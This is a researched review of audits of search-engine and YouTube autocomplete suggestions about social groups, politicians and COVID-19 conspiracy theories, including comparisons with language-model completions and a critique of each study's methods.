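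*Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022), by DisinfoLab, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, used a much broader definition of a negative suggestion. Its coders marked a suggestion as negative if it promoted a stereotype or linked the group with a topic that has no intrinsic connection to it. That definition would probably include "lonely" and "poor" as well. Even a flattering stereotype, such as Asians being good at maths, could count as negative. Under these rules, 59.7 percent of Google's suggestions about women were negative. Because the audits define "negative" differently, their percentages can't be compared.

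### Early audits of Google

In *Why do white people have thin lips?*, one of the first of these studies, the linguists Baker and Potts (2013) entered question words with names for 12 groups into Google and sorted the 2,690 questions it suggested by the qualities they mentioned. Baker (2013) reports in *In the press* that men, black people and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes. Suggestions about Muslims and Jews tended to concern their appearance or behaviour, and those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. Baker and Potts proposed that users should be able to flag a suggestion as offensive, and Google added a form for reporting suggestions four years later.

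In *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in Google's "autocomplete" Function* (2020), Roy and Ayalon recorded what Google's American site suggested for 720 search terms about older men and women, and derived their categories from the suggestions themselves. Suggestions about older men mostly concerned romance and sexuality, while those about older women concerned changes in the body and sexual and reproductive health.

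Roy and Ayalon regard these suggestions as stereotypes that could spread. The suggestions for men and women differ sharply, but a health question is harder to classify than an insult. Many older women want to know about changes in their own bodies, and a suggestion looks the same whether it comes from their searches or from someone else's joke.

### Which groups the filters cover

Baker and Potts's findings predate the broader rules against offensive suggestions that Google introduced in 2017. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) audited Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo using a list of groups arranged to match the categories that Google says it protects. They found heavy filtering of suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, and much less for age and gender. Google and DuckDuckGo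 filtered a great deal, and Yahoo far less.

In *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) report that one of the two stricter engines still completed "why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling", and the other completed "why are men so" with "shallow" and "self-absorbed". Yahoo completed "why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich", years after the outcry over a similar suggestion on Google.

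Of the three groups that Baker and Potts had found worst treated, black people and gay people therefore belonged by 2023 to categories that Google filtered heavily, but men did not. Google's filters also still left many suggestions about age, which Roy and Ayalon studied.

*Algorithmic probing* (Rogers, 2023) tested the change more directly by re-running queries that journalists and researchers had made notorious. Google had cleaned up most of the suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, but had left ageist suggestions and gender stereotypes about jobs. It also filtered more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. *Algorithmic power and African indigenous languages* (2022) describes a similar imbalance and attributes it to how companies police content in different languages and cultures, since there is no lack of online material in African languages.

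Re-running notorious queries probably makes Google's filtering look better than it is, because Google has had the most reason to fix the suggestions for those queries. Testing a fixed list of groups avoids this problem, because most of the query stems have never been in the news.

### Baidu and Google

Baidu is the main search engine in China, where people can't use Google, and it publishes no rules for its suggestions. Liu and colleagues translated the stem into Chinese in two ways, one formal and one conversational. The two versions returned 1,179 and 1,176 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both. A small change of wording replaced about half the suggestions, so an audit that relies on one stem may miss many of them. Requests from China, Italy and Singapore returned identical lists.

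On both Google and Baidu, more than half of the suggestions relevant to the question were negative in every rated category, except nationality on Google. Suggestions about age and gender were most often negative, which fits the finding that search engines filter those categories least. Baidu's suggestions were more negative than Google's in most categories, especially lifestyle, nationality, politics and religion. Suggestions about sexual orientation could not be rated because Google displayed none and all of Baidu's were off topic.

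The figures probably overstate hostility, since negative suggestions aren't always insults. Baidu's negative suggestions for poor people included "tired", "busy" and "difficult loans", which sound more like sympathy. Liu and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may misjudge Chinese text, and note that they adapted their groups from a study centred on the United States. They dropped some, such as "frat boys", that have no direct Chinese equivalent. A list drawn up in China would presumably include groups that Americans don't think about.

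### Race in YouTube's suggestions

YouTube's suggestions draw partly on its videos, so they can pick up jokes, song lyrics and film titles. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, built 84 search stems for each of four racial groups by combining group names such as "Asian man" with verbs such as "can" and "should". In July and August 2023 they entered each stem on three occasions from five American states while logged out. The suggestions from the other four states overlapped with New Jersey's by 87 to 97 percent.

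The researchers removed suggestions unrelated to race, such as those that used "white" as a colour, and then removed duplicates, which left 241.

| Group | Stems with a relevant suggestion, out of 84 | Different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 36 | 99 |
| Black | 35 | 95 |
| Asian | 17 | 37 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 10 |

Two of the researchers then sorted the suggestions into themes by hand, watching about ten of the top videos for each suggestion to learn what it referred to. Every suggestion about personal hygiene, lack of money or inappropriate behaviour concerned Black people, as did nine of the eleven about aggression, including "run like a black man is chasing you". YouTube also suggested phrases built on "white lives matter", a slogan that opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement use, but none built on "black lives matter". Because there were only six suggestions about hygiene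 and four each about money and inappropriate behaviour, the themes are better evidence of which kinds of stereotype appear than of how often they appear.

The videos sometimes reversed the meaning of a suggestion. "Black woman can't buy a dress" reads like a slur about poverty, but the top video showed staff in a bridal shop treating a Black customer worse than a white one. "Every black man should have a latte" led to a Black comedian's joke that holding a coffee makes Black men look safe to the police. A coder or user who saw only the text would misread the first suggestion.

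Some of the coding is open to dispute. Ha and colleagues treat "how often should a black man wash his hair" as a sign of an old stereotype about cleanliness, though they accept that Black people may ask it to learn how to care for textured hair. They read "can a white person wear a kimono" as evidence of cultural appropriation, but the person asking may be trying to avoid giving offence. Automatic sentiment ratings would not capture this context, but the results of close reading depend heavily on who does it.

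### What an empty list means

YouTube returned no relevant suggestions for 77 of the 84 stems about Hispanic people. Google displayed no suggestions for any of the seven sexual orientations that Liu and colleagues tested. Several causes can produce the same empty list. A filter may have removed every suggestion, or too few people may have typed the question for the service to offer any.

Suggestions may also be missing for technical reasons. Kayser-Bril reports that Bing responded so slowly in AlgorithmWatch's test of several search engines that some suggestions may never have reached the browser. Search engines can also filter suggestions for reasons other than preventing offence. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports in *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) that Baidu displayed no suggestions for "xi jin", the start of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name. Yet Baidu displayed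 suggestions for all 47 nationalities that Liu and colleagues tested.

Leidinger and Rogers treat missing suggestions as a sign of filtering. Liu and colleagues did the same, but cautioned that it is only a potential sign, and then examined the empty lists by hand. Baidu's empty lists were mostly for groups that few Chinese people talk about, such as boomers, hipsters and blondes, which suggests a lack of searches. Google's included homeless people, Black Americans and Asian kids, all familiar terms in English, which suggests filtering. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' sense of which terms are familiar, not on search counts.

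The pattern across groups strengthens the case that Google filters suggestions. Google displayed suggestions for only 24 of the 47 nationalities and 9 of the 30 peoples. A shortage of searches might explain an empty list for pansexual people, but it is unlikely to explain one for gay people or lesbians. If Yahoo suggests an ending for a question about Jews and Google suggests none, that also makes a shortage of searches a less likely explanation, because enough people ask the question somewhere.

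Liu and colleagues also looked at suggestions that changed the question or the group, as a second possible sign of filtering. These made up 53 percent of Google's suggestions and 41 percent of Baidu's. On Baidu, "why are bisexual people so" led to a question about why people can't talk about bisexuality. A filter that removes the obvious endings could cause this, but it could also happen because users rarely phrase the question that way. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which it was.

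Ha and colleagues concluded from missing suggestions that YouTube under-represents Asian and Hispanic people. They acknowledged that people may say "Latino" or "Mexican" far more often than "Hispanic", so the audit may have used the wrong word. Repeating the test with those words would show whether that explains the gap. DisinfoLab less cautiously took it as proof of filtering that Google completed "can women" but not "can black women", although people probably also search for the longer phrase less often.

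How an auditor treats queries that return no suggestions can change how the engines compare. In AlgorithmWatch's test, Bing displayed relatively few slanderous or false suggestions overall, but among the 762 queries for which the engines returned suggestions, it displayed more slanderous ones than Google.

Filtering can also change which groups appear to get the most negative suggestions. Sexuality had the highest negative share of any category in DisinfoLab's Google results, at 45 percent, even though Leidinger and Rogers found it among the most heavily filtered. DisinfoLab could only code the suggestions Google displayed. The published percentages imply that 36 of the 62 negative suggestions were about asexual people, a group the filter had apparently missed while removing many suggestions about others. A user who typed a question about sexuality would often have seen no suggestions, and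 the 45 percent figure excludes those cases.

### Tests of generated suggestions

A language model can continue any stem, including those for which a search engine offers no suggestions. DisinfoLab gave the same 265 stems to Google and to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and coded 1,645 suggestions from each, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion*.

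| Category | Suggestions from each system | Google, negative | GPT-3, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 363 | 41.9% | 55.4% |
| Sexuality | 137 | 45.3% | 60.6% |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 585 | 32.8% | 43.6% |
| Religion | 560 | 16.1% | 32.5% |
| All | 1,645 | 30.2% | 43.8% |

GPT-3 had no filter at the time and only warned users about potentially contentious text. DisinfoLab left out groups that combine two identities, such as Black women, because Google offered no suggestions for most of them. The table may therefore understate the difference between the two systems, since it leaves out any insults GPT-3 would have produced for those groups.

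Companies have since trained their models to refuse offensive requests. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Leidinger and Rogers tested whether that training covers stereotypes. They had seven models add a few words to 12 stems, such as "why do X" and "what should X", with each of more than 170 groups in place of X. Llama-2, from Meta, refused to complete about 72 percent of the stems, while Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, refused none. A classifier labelled 162 of Falcon's answers as toxic, compared with 26 from the other six models combined. Falcon sometimes completed a stem with a stereotype and then apologised for it.

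A refusal is easier to interpret than an empty list because it is explicit, but it can be just as arbitrary. The word "gay" triggered refusals in several models, while "bisexual" and "asexual" rarely did. Most of the models' toxic answers were about peoples and ethnicities, whereas Google and DuckDuckGo filter this category heavily.

The test most relevant to search removed the chat format, the hidden markers indicating that a model is answering a user. This made the models behave more like autocomplete. Refusals dropped sharply, and the total number of toxic answers rose from 188 to 929. Llama-2's count rose from 1 to 136. Falcon was the exception, with its count falling from 162 to 90. In this condition, adding an instruction to be safe worsened the results for six of the seven models.

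Part of the increase comes from the models answering more stems, but the result shows that a model's good behaviour as a chatbot doesn't carry over when a service uses the model to finish people's sentences. The seven models are small and date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They also had none of the extra training or filtering that a search company would add, such as the safety reward in Yuan and colleagues' app-search system.

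Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest, told three models to propose three further searches for a user who had just entered a query. They asked the models for breadth and variety and did not mention any group. They first presented the paper, *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, at a workshop in August 2025.

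| User's query | Model | One of the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| food for tall women | GPT-4o | best diets for maintaining healthy weight in tall women |
| food for short men | GPT-4 Turbo | best diet for increasing height |
| self-care practices for men | GPT-4o | self-care routines for men with busy schedules |
| gay wedding for an interracial couple | Llama 3 | interracial marriage statistics |
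| diet tips for fat women | Llama 3 | healthy weight loss strategies for women over 40 |

The problem with these suggestions is that the model has added an assumption about the user, such as that a tall woman who asks about food wants to watch her weight. None of them is an insult, and most would probably pass a filter for offensive words. Autocomplete based on search logs would offer the same words only if other people had typed them. Herlihy and colleagues also found that simply prohibiting mention of sensitive traits can make suggestions less relevant. When they told GPT-4o never to mention age or other sensitive traits, a search for "outfits for women 50+" led to suggestions about timeless style and professional settings, which ignored what the user had asked for.

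The Pinterest study lists examples but doesn't report how often they occurred, so such suggestions could be one in ten or one in a thousand. Some examples are also debatable. A couple planning a wedding might want the legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo suggested. Users may never see the suggestions directly, since a service can use them internally to choose what to recommend.

These examples show a limit of question stems such as "why are X so", which find stereotypes only where someone has already typed a leading question about a group. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) instead tested the search boxes of Amazon and Target by entering the names of children's products and counting how often the sites added a gender, as in "cars for boys". A similar test with ordinary queries would suit generated suggestions better than question stems.

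### Do suggestions only mirror what people search?

Critics usually object that these audits blame the search engine for its users' prejudices. Google made this argument for years, and some of the auditors partly agree. Mail Online reported Baker and Potts's study under the headline "Is Google making us RACIST?" In *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*, Potts (2013) replied that the newspaper had cause and effect backwards, since users may have made Google racist. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij chose search engines as a source because people at home type questions that reveal stereotypes they would hide from an interviewer. On this view, removing a suggestion hides the prejudice without reducing it.

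The audits suggest that autocomplete is a poor reflection of what the public searches for. Different engines return different lists for the same question, and two ways of wording a question in Chinese produced largely different suggestions. Google says that it doesn't simply display the most common queries. Graham (2023), in *The ethical dimensions of Google Autocomplete*, adds that the company has switched between calling the results completions, suggestions and predictions, which keeps changing the grounds for criticising them. If Google removes suggestions about religion and leaves those about old people, the list reflects Google's priorities as well as the public's.

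A more fundamental reply is that displaying the stereotypes does harm even though they come from users. Its best-known advocate is Safiya Noble, an American scholar of information whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examines how Google represented Black women and girls. Noble argues that people trust search engines much as they trust libraries, even though search engines are advertising businesses, and that this trust gives what they display an authority the original searchers never had. In *Problematic ‘predictions’?* (2020), Chonka, Diepeveen and Haile apply the argument to Google's suggestions in East African languages.

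Roy and Ayalon propose that this could work through incidental learning, in which people absorb information they weren't looking for. Baker and Potts point to the feedback loop between clicks and popularity, in a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*.

Noble's reply is convincing about responsibility. A newspaper that prints an abusive letter is responsible for printing it even if a reader wrote it, and search engines likewise choose what to display. But the claim about authority is a prediction about how people react, and no published experiment has tested it with stereotyped suggestions. Baker and Potts did not claim that readers come to believe the stereotypes, though Baker thought that young or uncritical users might, and that people who already held such views might feel vindicated.

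Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) summarises a study of users by Shagun Jhaver, one of the researchers on the YouTube audit. Participants saw suggestions as the output of an opaque system rather than as neutral. They could describe cases where a suggestion would be inappropriate, and drew on their experience of social media to say how companies should handle such cases. People who see suggestions this way may give them less authority than Noble supposes, though participants thinking about suggestions for a study are probably more critical than someone typing in a hurry.

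The pages people find after clicking a suggestion also matter. Potts describes an informal check by Nic Subtirelu, then a doctoral student in linguistics, who followed the results for "why do black people have big lips". Most of the pages were honest attempts to answer the question, and many included the point that it overgeneralised, though Subtirelu also found traces of white supremacist pseudo-science. People who read the suggestion without clicking on it don't see those corrections.

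### How many people see the suggestions

All these audits count the suggestions that appear when a researcher types a stem. They don't record how many other people type that stem, and they usually give every stem equal weight.

An audit that counts every stem equally can misstate how often users see negative suggestions. Suppose an auditor tests two stems that each return ten suggestions. People type the first 10,000 times a month, and one of its suggestions is negative. They type the second 50 times a month, and nine of its suggestions are negative. The auditor finds that 10 of the 20 suggestions, or 50 percent, are negative. But users see 100,500 suggestions in a month, of which 10,450, or 10.4 percent, are negative. If the popular stem were the one with nine negative suggestions, the auditor would still report 50 percent, but 89.6 percent of the suggestions users see would be negative.

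Suppose people type a stem n times, and it returns d suggestions, of which b are negative. An audit reports the negative share of suggestions across all stems, Σb / Σd, but the negative share of the suggestions people see is Σnb / Σnd. The two are equal if every stem is equally popular, which is very unlikely for a list that includes both women and pansexual people.

Only the search companies know n for their own services. An auditor who had that number still wouldn't know how many people looked at the list, read as far as the negative suggestion or chose it. The people who type "why are Jews so" are also unlikely to be representative of the public. Some of them already have a stereotype in mind, and the suggestion may only save them typing. Suggestions are probably more able to give someone a new idea when the prefix is neutral, as with Cadwalladr's "are jews". The popular stem "why are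 X so" doesn't test that case.

Audits from logged-out browsers also leave out any changes that Google and YouTube make to the list because of a user's past activity.

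## Audits of suggestions about politicians, elections and conspiracy theories

People who want to know about a politician usually type the name, so most auditors of political suggestions start from names instead of leading questions such as "why are X so". These neutral prefixes make the audits closer to ordinary searching than audits of suggestions about social groups. However, a search engine returns only about ten suggestions for a name, too few to show a pattern for one politician. Auditors therefore cover hundreds of politicians, collect the same lists for months, or follow the suggestions to see where they lead.

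### Recursive querying

*Auditing Autocomplete*, a 2019 paper by Ronald Robertson, Jiang, Lazer and Wilson, presents a method for following search suggestions. Robertson was also Epstein's co-author on the 2015 ranking experiments. The auditor submits a query, then each suggestion it returns, and repeats this for a set number of steps. The result is a network in which every query points to the suggestions it produced.

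The page for Robertson's program *suggests* gives an example from 21 May 2019, when the program sent Google the word "abortion". Google returned ten suggestions, including "abortion laws 2019", "abortion pill" and "abortion movie". The program then submitted each of these, and for "abortion laws 2019" Google suggested "abortion laws 2019 georgia". Georgia's governor had signed a strict abortion law two weeks earlier. The program keeps only the words added at each step, so this branch of the network runs from "abortion" to "laws 2019" to "georgia". Georgia was not among the suggestions for "abortion", but anyone who typed that word could reach it in two clicks.

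A few steps later, the same crawl reached "cast of unplanned wedding", apparently through *Unplanned*, an anti-abortion film. Auditors therefore have to remove branches of the network that have strayed from the subject.

According to Haak and Schaer's *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2022), the 2019 study found that Google returned more suggestions than Bing, and more varied ones. The 2019 study was not designed to measure bias, but its method exposes suggestions that an audit of only the first list would miss. In Haak and Schaer's own data, one branch starting from Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, narrowed towards her home, from "address" to "address private" to "address private potsdam".

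### Politicians in the German parliament

*An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic audit of suggestions about politicians. The researchers sent the names of 629 members of the German parliament to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day from 13 February to 19 June 2017, ahead of that September's election. The three engines returned 10,357 different suggestions, only 85 of which appeared on all three. Part of the difference arose because the researchers used German settings for Google and Bing but English settings for DuckDuckGo.

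The researchers kept only single-word suggestions and used software to place words with similar meanings close together. The words fell into three groups:

| Topic | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and economics | 717 | treasurer, minister of transport, prosecutor |
| Personal and emotional | 1,251 | pregnant, wife, tie |
| Places | 1,072 | Kassel, Fulda |

For each politician they then calculated

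share of a topic = distinct suggestions on that topic / all the politician's distinct suggestions,

and tested whether the share varied with gender, age, home state and party.

The share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points higher for women than for men. The model predicts that about 27 percent of suggestions will be personal for a 40-year-old woman in the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) from Baden-Württemberg, compared with 25 percent for a man of the same age, party and state. The political share did not differ significantly by gender. The personal share fell by 2 points for every ten years of age. Compared with CDU politicians, it was about 4 points higher for politicians in the Greens and about 6 points higher for those in the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party.

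These differences are small, and all the characteristics together explained only 6 percent of the variation. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since about one of the model's 21 coefficients would pass the usual significance threshold by chance alone. Five passed, but only the age effect remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The method also can't detect the bias that people complain about most, because it classifies suggestions by topic without distinguishing accusations. It counts "prosecutor" as politics whether the word refers to a politician's former job or to a criminal investigation. It also left out longer suggestions, including any accusation that took two words.

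### Weighting suggestions by rank and frequency

Bonart and colleagues counted each distinct suggestion once, whether it headed the list for four months or appeared at the bottom for half a day. In their 2021 study, Haak and Schaer replaced this count with a score that reflects how prominently the engine displayed a topic. They borrowed it from research on ranking search results, where it is called discounted cumulative gain. For a given name and topic, let P(i) be the share of the suggestions in place i, over the whole period, that belong to the topic. Then

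score = Σ (2^P(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1), where the sum runs over places 1 to 10.

The numerator grows with the frequency of the topic, and the denominator reduces the contribution of lower-ranked suggestions. Each hypothetical example below has one personal suggestion and no others on that topic.

| When and where the suggestion appears | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First place, all the time | (2¹ − 1) / log₂ 2 | 1.00 |
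| Third place, all the time | (2¹ − 1) / log₂ 4 | 0.50 |
| First place, half the time | (2^0.5 − 1) / log₂ 2 | 0.41 |

The earlier method would treat the three cases alike. The new score separates them, though it is debatable whether a suggestion shown half the time should count for 0.41 instead of 0.50. Haak and Schaer also calculated a second version, which divides the score by the highest value the same shares could produce in any order. This removes the effect of how often the topic appears and leaves mainly the effect of position, so the three cases score 1, 0.5 and 1.

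They applied both measures to 34 months of suggestions from the same three engines, with complete information on 1,227 politicians. Political topics scored 0.49 on average for women and 0.70 for men, and political suggestions appeared about one place lower for women. Bonart and colleagues had found a gender gap in personal topics, but here the difference was not significant. Older politicians again had fewer personal suggestions, and this time also more political ones. The model explained between 1 and 7 percent of the variation, depending on the topic.

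The weighted score better reflects what a user is likely to notice. It still measures only what is displayed, because nobody has tested whether a topic with twice the score makes twice the impression on users.

### An opposite result from deeper suggestions

In February 2022, Haak and Schaer used recursive querying, in which suggestions are entered as new queries, to study 55 leading German politicians, including federal ministers, state premiers and party leaders. They first entered each name into Google alone and then with each letter from a to z after it, which can return up to 270 suggestions instead of ten. They followed the suggestions to a depth of eight steps over two days.

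The crawl collected 21,407 suggestions for all 55 names. Each network would have held billions if every query had returned ten new suggestions, but branches soon ran out or repeated themselves. After removing the politicians' names, Haak and Schaer had an average of 307 different suggestions per politician, from 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, the mayor of Bremen, to 800 for Chancellor Olaf Scholz. They dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most of the suggestions were about a more famous footballer with the same name.

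This time women had significantly more political suggestions than men.

| | Bonart and colleagues, 2019 | Haak and Schaer, 2021 | Haak and Schaer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians analysed | 629 | 1,227 | 54 |
| Period | Four months in 2017 | 34 months | Two days in 2022 |
| What they counted | Distinct single words | Words weighted by rank and frequency | Distinct suggestions up to eight steps deep |
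| Political suggestions for women | No significant difference | Fewer, and lower in the list | More |
| Personal suggestions for women | 2.4 points more | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Haak and Schaer suggest that the first list may differ from the suggestions further down, or that grouping short phrases by topic may not work well enough. A simpler explanation is that the women in the sample held different offices from the men. Half the ministers in the cabinet that took office in December 2021 were women, while most state premiers were men. Current ministers had significantly more political suggestions than other politicians, and the gender comparison did not control for office, so it may reflect that difference. The result was also barely statistically significant.

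The three German studies therefore don't establish that search engines treat women in politics differently, but they do show how much an audit's result can depend on which suggestions the auditor counts. A deep network of suggestions also includes many that few people will ever see, because reaching the eighth step means accepting seven suggestions in a row.

### Audits of American politics

Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, tried to measure the slant of suggestions rather than their topic. They took 20 subjects in American news, such as abortion, nuclear power and the two main parties, from the Qbias collection of Google and Bing suggestions. GPT-4 rated each suggestion from 0 to 100, using criteria that covered ideology, insults, false information and suitability for children. The researchers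 counted suggestions rated above 10 as biased.

By this standard, 21 percent of Bing's 5,009 unique suggestions were biased, compared with 16.7 percent of Google's 4,048. Counting duplicates, Bing had returned nearly all of the 5,400 possible suggestions and Google only about 80 percent. Google's filters may have removed some of the most slanted suggestions, which would explain both its shorter lists and its lower share of biased suggestions.

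GPT-4 was poor at fine distinctions on a scale of 100, so the researchers also had it compare suggestions in pairs and pick the more biased one. They turned 6,916 such choices into scores with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Every suggestion starts at 1,200 points, and a suggestion rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

After each comparison, a suggestion's rating changes by 16 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected result. If two suggestions are both rated 1,200, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,208 and the loser falls to 1,192. Beating a much higher-rated suggestion earns more points than beating an equally rated one.

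The most severely biased suggestions were about Democrats, and Bing's suggestions about both parties were more biased than Google's. But the scores measure only the strength of a slant, not its direction. One of the ten highest-scoring suggestions was "democrats say men can get pregnant", which is more likely to come from the party's critics than its supporters. So a high score for the topic "Democrats" could mean that the suggestions are hostile to the party. The researchers also had no human ratings of suggestions to check GPT-4 against, although its rankings matched people's well in a separate test on how simple a text is.

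Haak has since extended the work to 352 American politicians. Axel Bruns, a political communication researcher, described the results from a conference talk in *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions* (2025). Haak's team queried Google and Bing with each name and each letter of the alphabet, collected about 47,000 different suggestions and again used language models to compare them in pairs. This time biased suggestions were slightly more common on Google than on Bing, but Bing's were more strongly biased on average. On both engines, biased suggestions tended to appear lower in the list. Republicans and younger politicians had more of them, as did famous politicians on Google.

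The result for Republicans is the closest any of these audits comes to finding a difference between parties in American search suggestions. It could arise from a search engine's choices, from what people type about Republicans, or from the Republicans in the sample being better known. Bruns's notes don't include the sizes of the differences or mention whether the party comparison accounted for how well known the politicians were. Data collection is continuing and should eventually show whether the gap lasts.

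### COVID-19 conspiracy theories

*COVID19 is_* (Houli, Radford and Singh, 2021) audited Google's suggestions for "coronavirus is", "corona virus is" and "COVID-19 is". The researchers' program collected 21,133 English suggestions in 76 randomly chosen countries on 35 days between 25 March and 14 May 2020. They classed 5,056 of the suggestions, or 24 percent, as related to conspiracy theories.

The researchers identified conspiracy-related suggestions by 15 keywords. The most common were "man-made" (1,421 suggestions), "not bad" (979), "weapon" (690), "distraction" (487) and "not real" (463). About 42 percent of these suggestions presented the virus as man-made or a weapon, and 44 percent cast doubt on whether it was real or serious.

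The 24 percent figure depends on some generous decisions about what to count. A person who searched for "coronavirus is not bad" in March 2020 may have wanted reassurance rather than a conspiracy theory. Without "not bad" and "over-blown", the share falls to 18 percent. The wording of the prefix also makes claims more likely, as question stems do. When Robertson's program sent Google "geese are" in 2019, Google suggested "evil", "mean" and "jerks".

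A larger problem is that the total counts the same suggestions many times. Thirteen countries returned identical numbers, 717 suggestions with 274 (38 percent) related to conspiracies. Google was almost certainly giving all of them one list. Those countries account for 3,562 of the 5,056 conspiracy-related suggestions, or 70 percent. Counting their list once lowers the overall share of suggestions related to conspiracies to 14 percent. Houli and colleagues acknowledge the identical results as a limitation but include them in the headline figures.

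The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The share was 38 percent in Australia, 21 percent in Russia and zero in Germany, Italy and Brazil. Houli and colleagues suggest that countries with less suppression of information had higher shares, but Germans, Italians and Brazilians mostly search in their own languages, and the audit covered only English. The zero for Germany may mean only that few people there type "coronavirus is man-made" into Google.

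The strongest finding is that Google's conspiracy-related suggestions later disappeared. In a preliminary test after the study, Google returned none in any of the 76 countries. Google had said in March 2020 that it was working to protect users from conspiracy theories, and a fall to zero everywhere is far more likely to come from filtering than from a sudden loss of interest.

Houli and colleagues go further and conclude that the suggestions helped the theories spread like an infection. Their data can't support this, because they had no record of how many people typed the prefixes, accepted a suggestion or believed it afterwards. Google Trends showed that people were searching for these phrases in the same months, but some of them may have picked up the phrases from the news or friends.

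### Named people

The Canadian researcher Ahmed Al-Rawi and colleagues studied the short descriptions that Google puts under well-known people's names in the drop-down list. For their article *How Google Autocomplete Algorithms about Conspiracy Theorists Mislead the Public*, described in SFU (2022), they looked up 37 known conspiracy theorists and found that none of the descriptions reflected the person's conspiracy activity. Al-Rawi later wrote that the far-right figure Tommy Robinson was described in English as a "British-English political activist" and had no description in Arabic.

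Unlike a search suggestion, Google's description of a person is not something people searched for or something the user can submit, so Google can't defend it as a record of what people type. The descriptions Al-Rawi criticises are more often incomplete than false, and a label such as "conspiracy theorist" would expose Google to the kind of complaint that R.S. took to court in Germany. The study doesn't show whether a bland description makes anyone trust the person more.

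False statements about people also turn up in ordinary autocompletions. In 2020 Kayser-Bril submitted 33 prefixes, such as "Angela Merkel ist" (Angela Merkel is), to four search engines. The prefixes were in three languages and covered seven people and five groups. The 1,117 queries returned 5,365 suggestions. About a fifth of these were slanderous or demeaning, and about a tenth were false, such as that a living person was dead. Yahoo returned by far the most of both kinds. The prefixes again invited claims, so the proportions would probably be lower for a name alone.

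### Do search engines favour one party?

Critics in the United States have mostly accused Google of hiding suggestions to help Democrats, as in SourceFed's video about Hillary Clinton and the complaints after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. Another complaint in 2016 was that Google filtered out suggestions for "Crooked Hillary", Trump's nickname for Clinton. Google answered that its removal filters work the same way for every candidate, according to Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search*. It pointed out that typing the full name, as in "Crooked Hillary Clinton" or "Lying Ted Cruz", produced no suggestions.

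The audits support some of the critics' observations. Search engines display very different suggestions for the same politician, and Google displays fewer suggestions than Bing on political subjects. A filter that treats every politician alike could explain both findings, as it could SourceFed's comparison.

In Haak and Schaer's 2021 study, politicians from both the Greens and the far-right Alternative for Germany had more prominent personal suggestions and less prominent political ones than CDU politicians, so the German results don't fit a simple lean to the left or right. The American results point towards more biased suggestions about Republicans, but they don't include the direction of the bias or the number of searches behind it.

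These audits analyse the suggestions an engine displays, while critics mainly complain about missing ones. In 2016, PolitiFact paired the names of a few politicians from both parties with accusations to see which phrases Google completed. None of these audits has done this on a large scale. A larger test could use Google Trends to estimate roughly how often people search for each phrase, which PolitiFact didn't know.

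Without such a test, there is no evidence that Google's real suggestion lists are as one-sided as those in the voting experiment by Epstein and colleagues.

### Change over time and personal histories

An audit of a single day may be out of date by the time it is published. Bonart and colleagues tracked Google's suggestions for the same politicians over a year, comparing lists with a measure that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and gives more weight to the top places. Consecutive lists scored 0.98 on average, but after a year the score against the first list had fallen to about 0.45. Some suggestions stayed throughout, while others came and went, apparently with the news. The lists for well-known politicians such as Angela Merkel seemed to change more, so single-day audits are least reliable for the politicians voters look up most.

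Like most audits of social groups, these collect the suggestions shown to a user with no search history. Bonart's and Haak's programs did not log in, and Houli and colleagues sent every request from a server in Virginia, changing only the country code. This keeps personalization from distorting comparisons between politicians, but a voter who has spent weeks reading about one candidate may see a different list. To capture such differences, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, built a browser extension that collected results and autocompletions for political queries from participants' own browsers. However, people willing to install the extension may not be typical voters.

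### Auditors' access to search engines

Nearly all of this research depends on software that sends thousands of queries to a search engine, and search companies don't have to allow it. Robertson's program waits about a second between queries because Google blocks anyone who goes faster. At that speed, the example crawl for "abortion" took more than 13 minutes. An audit of hundreds of politicians at the same depth would take days, and the suggestions could change in that time.

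A lawsuit could also have made automated collection legally riskier. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. SerpApi also sells Google's autocompletions, but the lawsuit concerned search results. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and Google argued that its system for blocking automated searches was such a lock.

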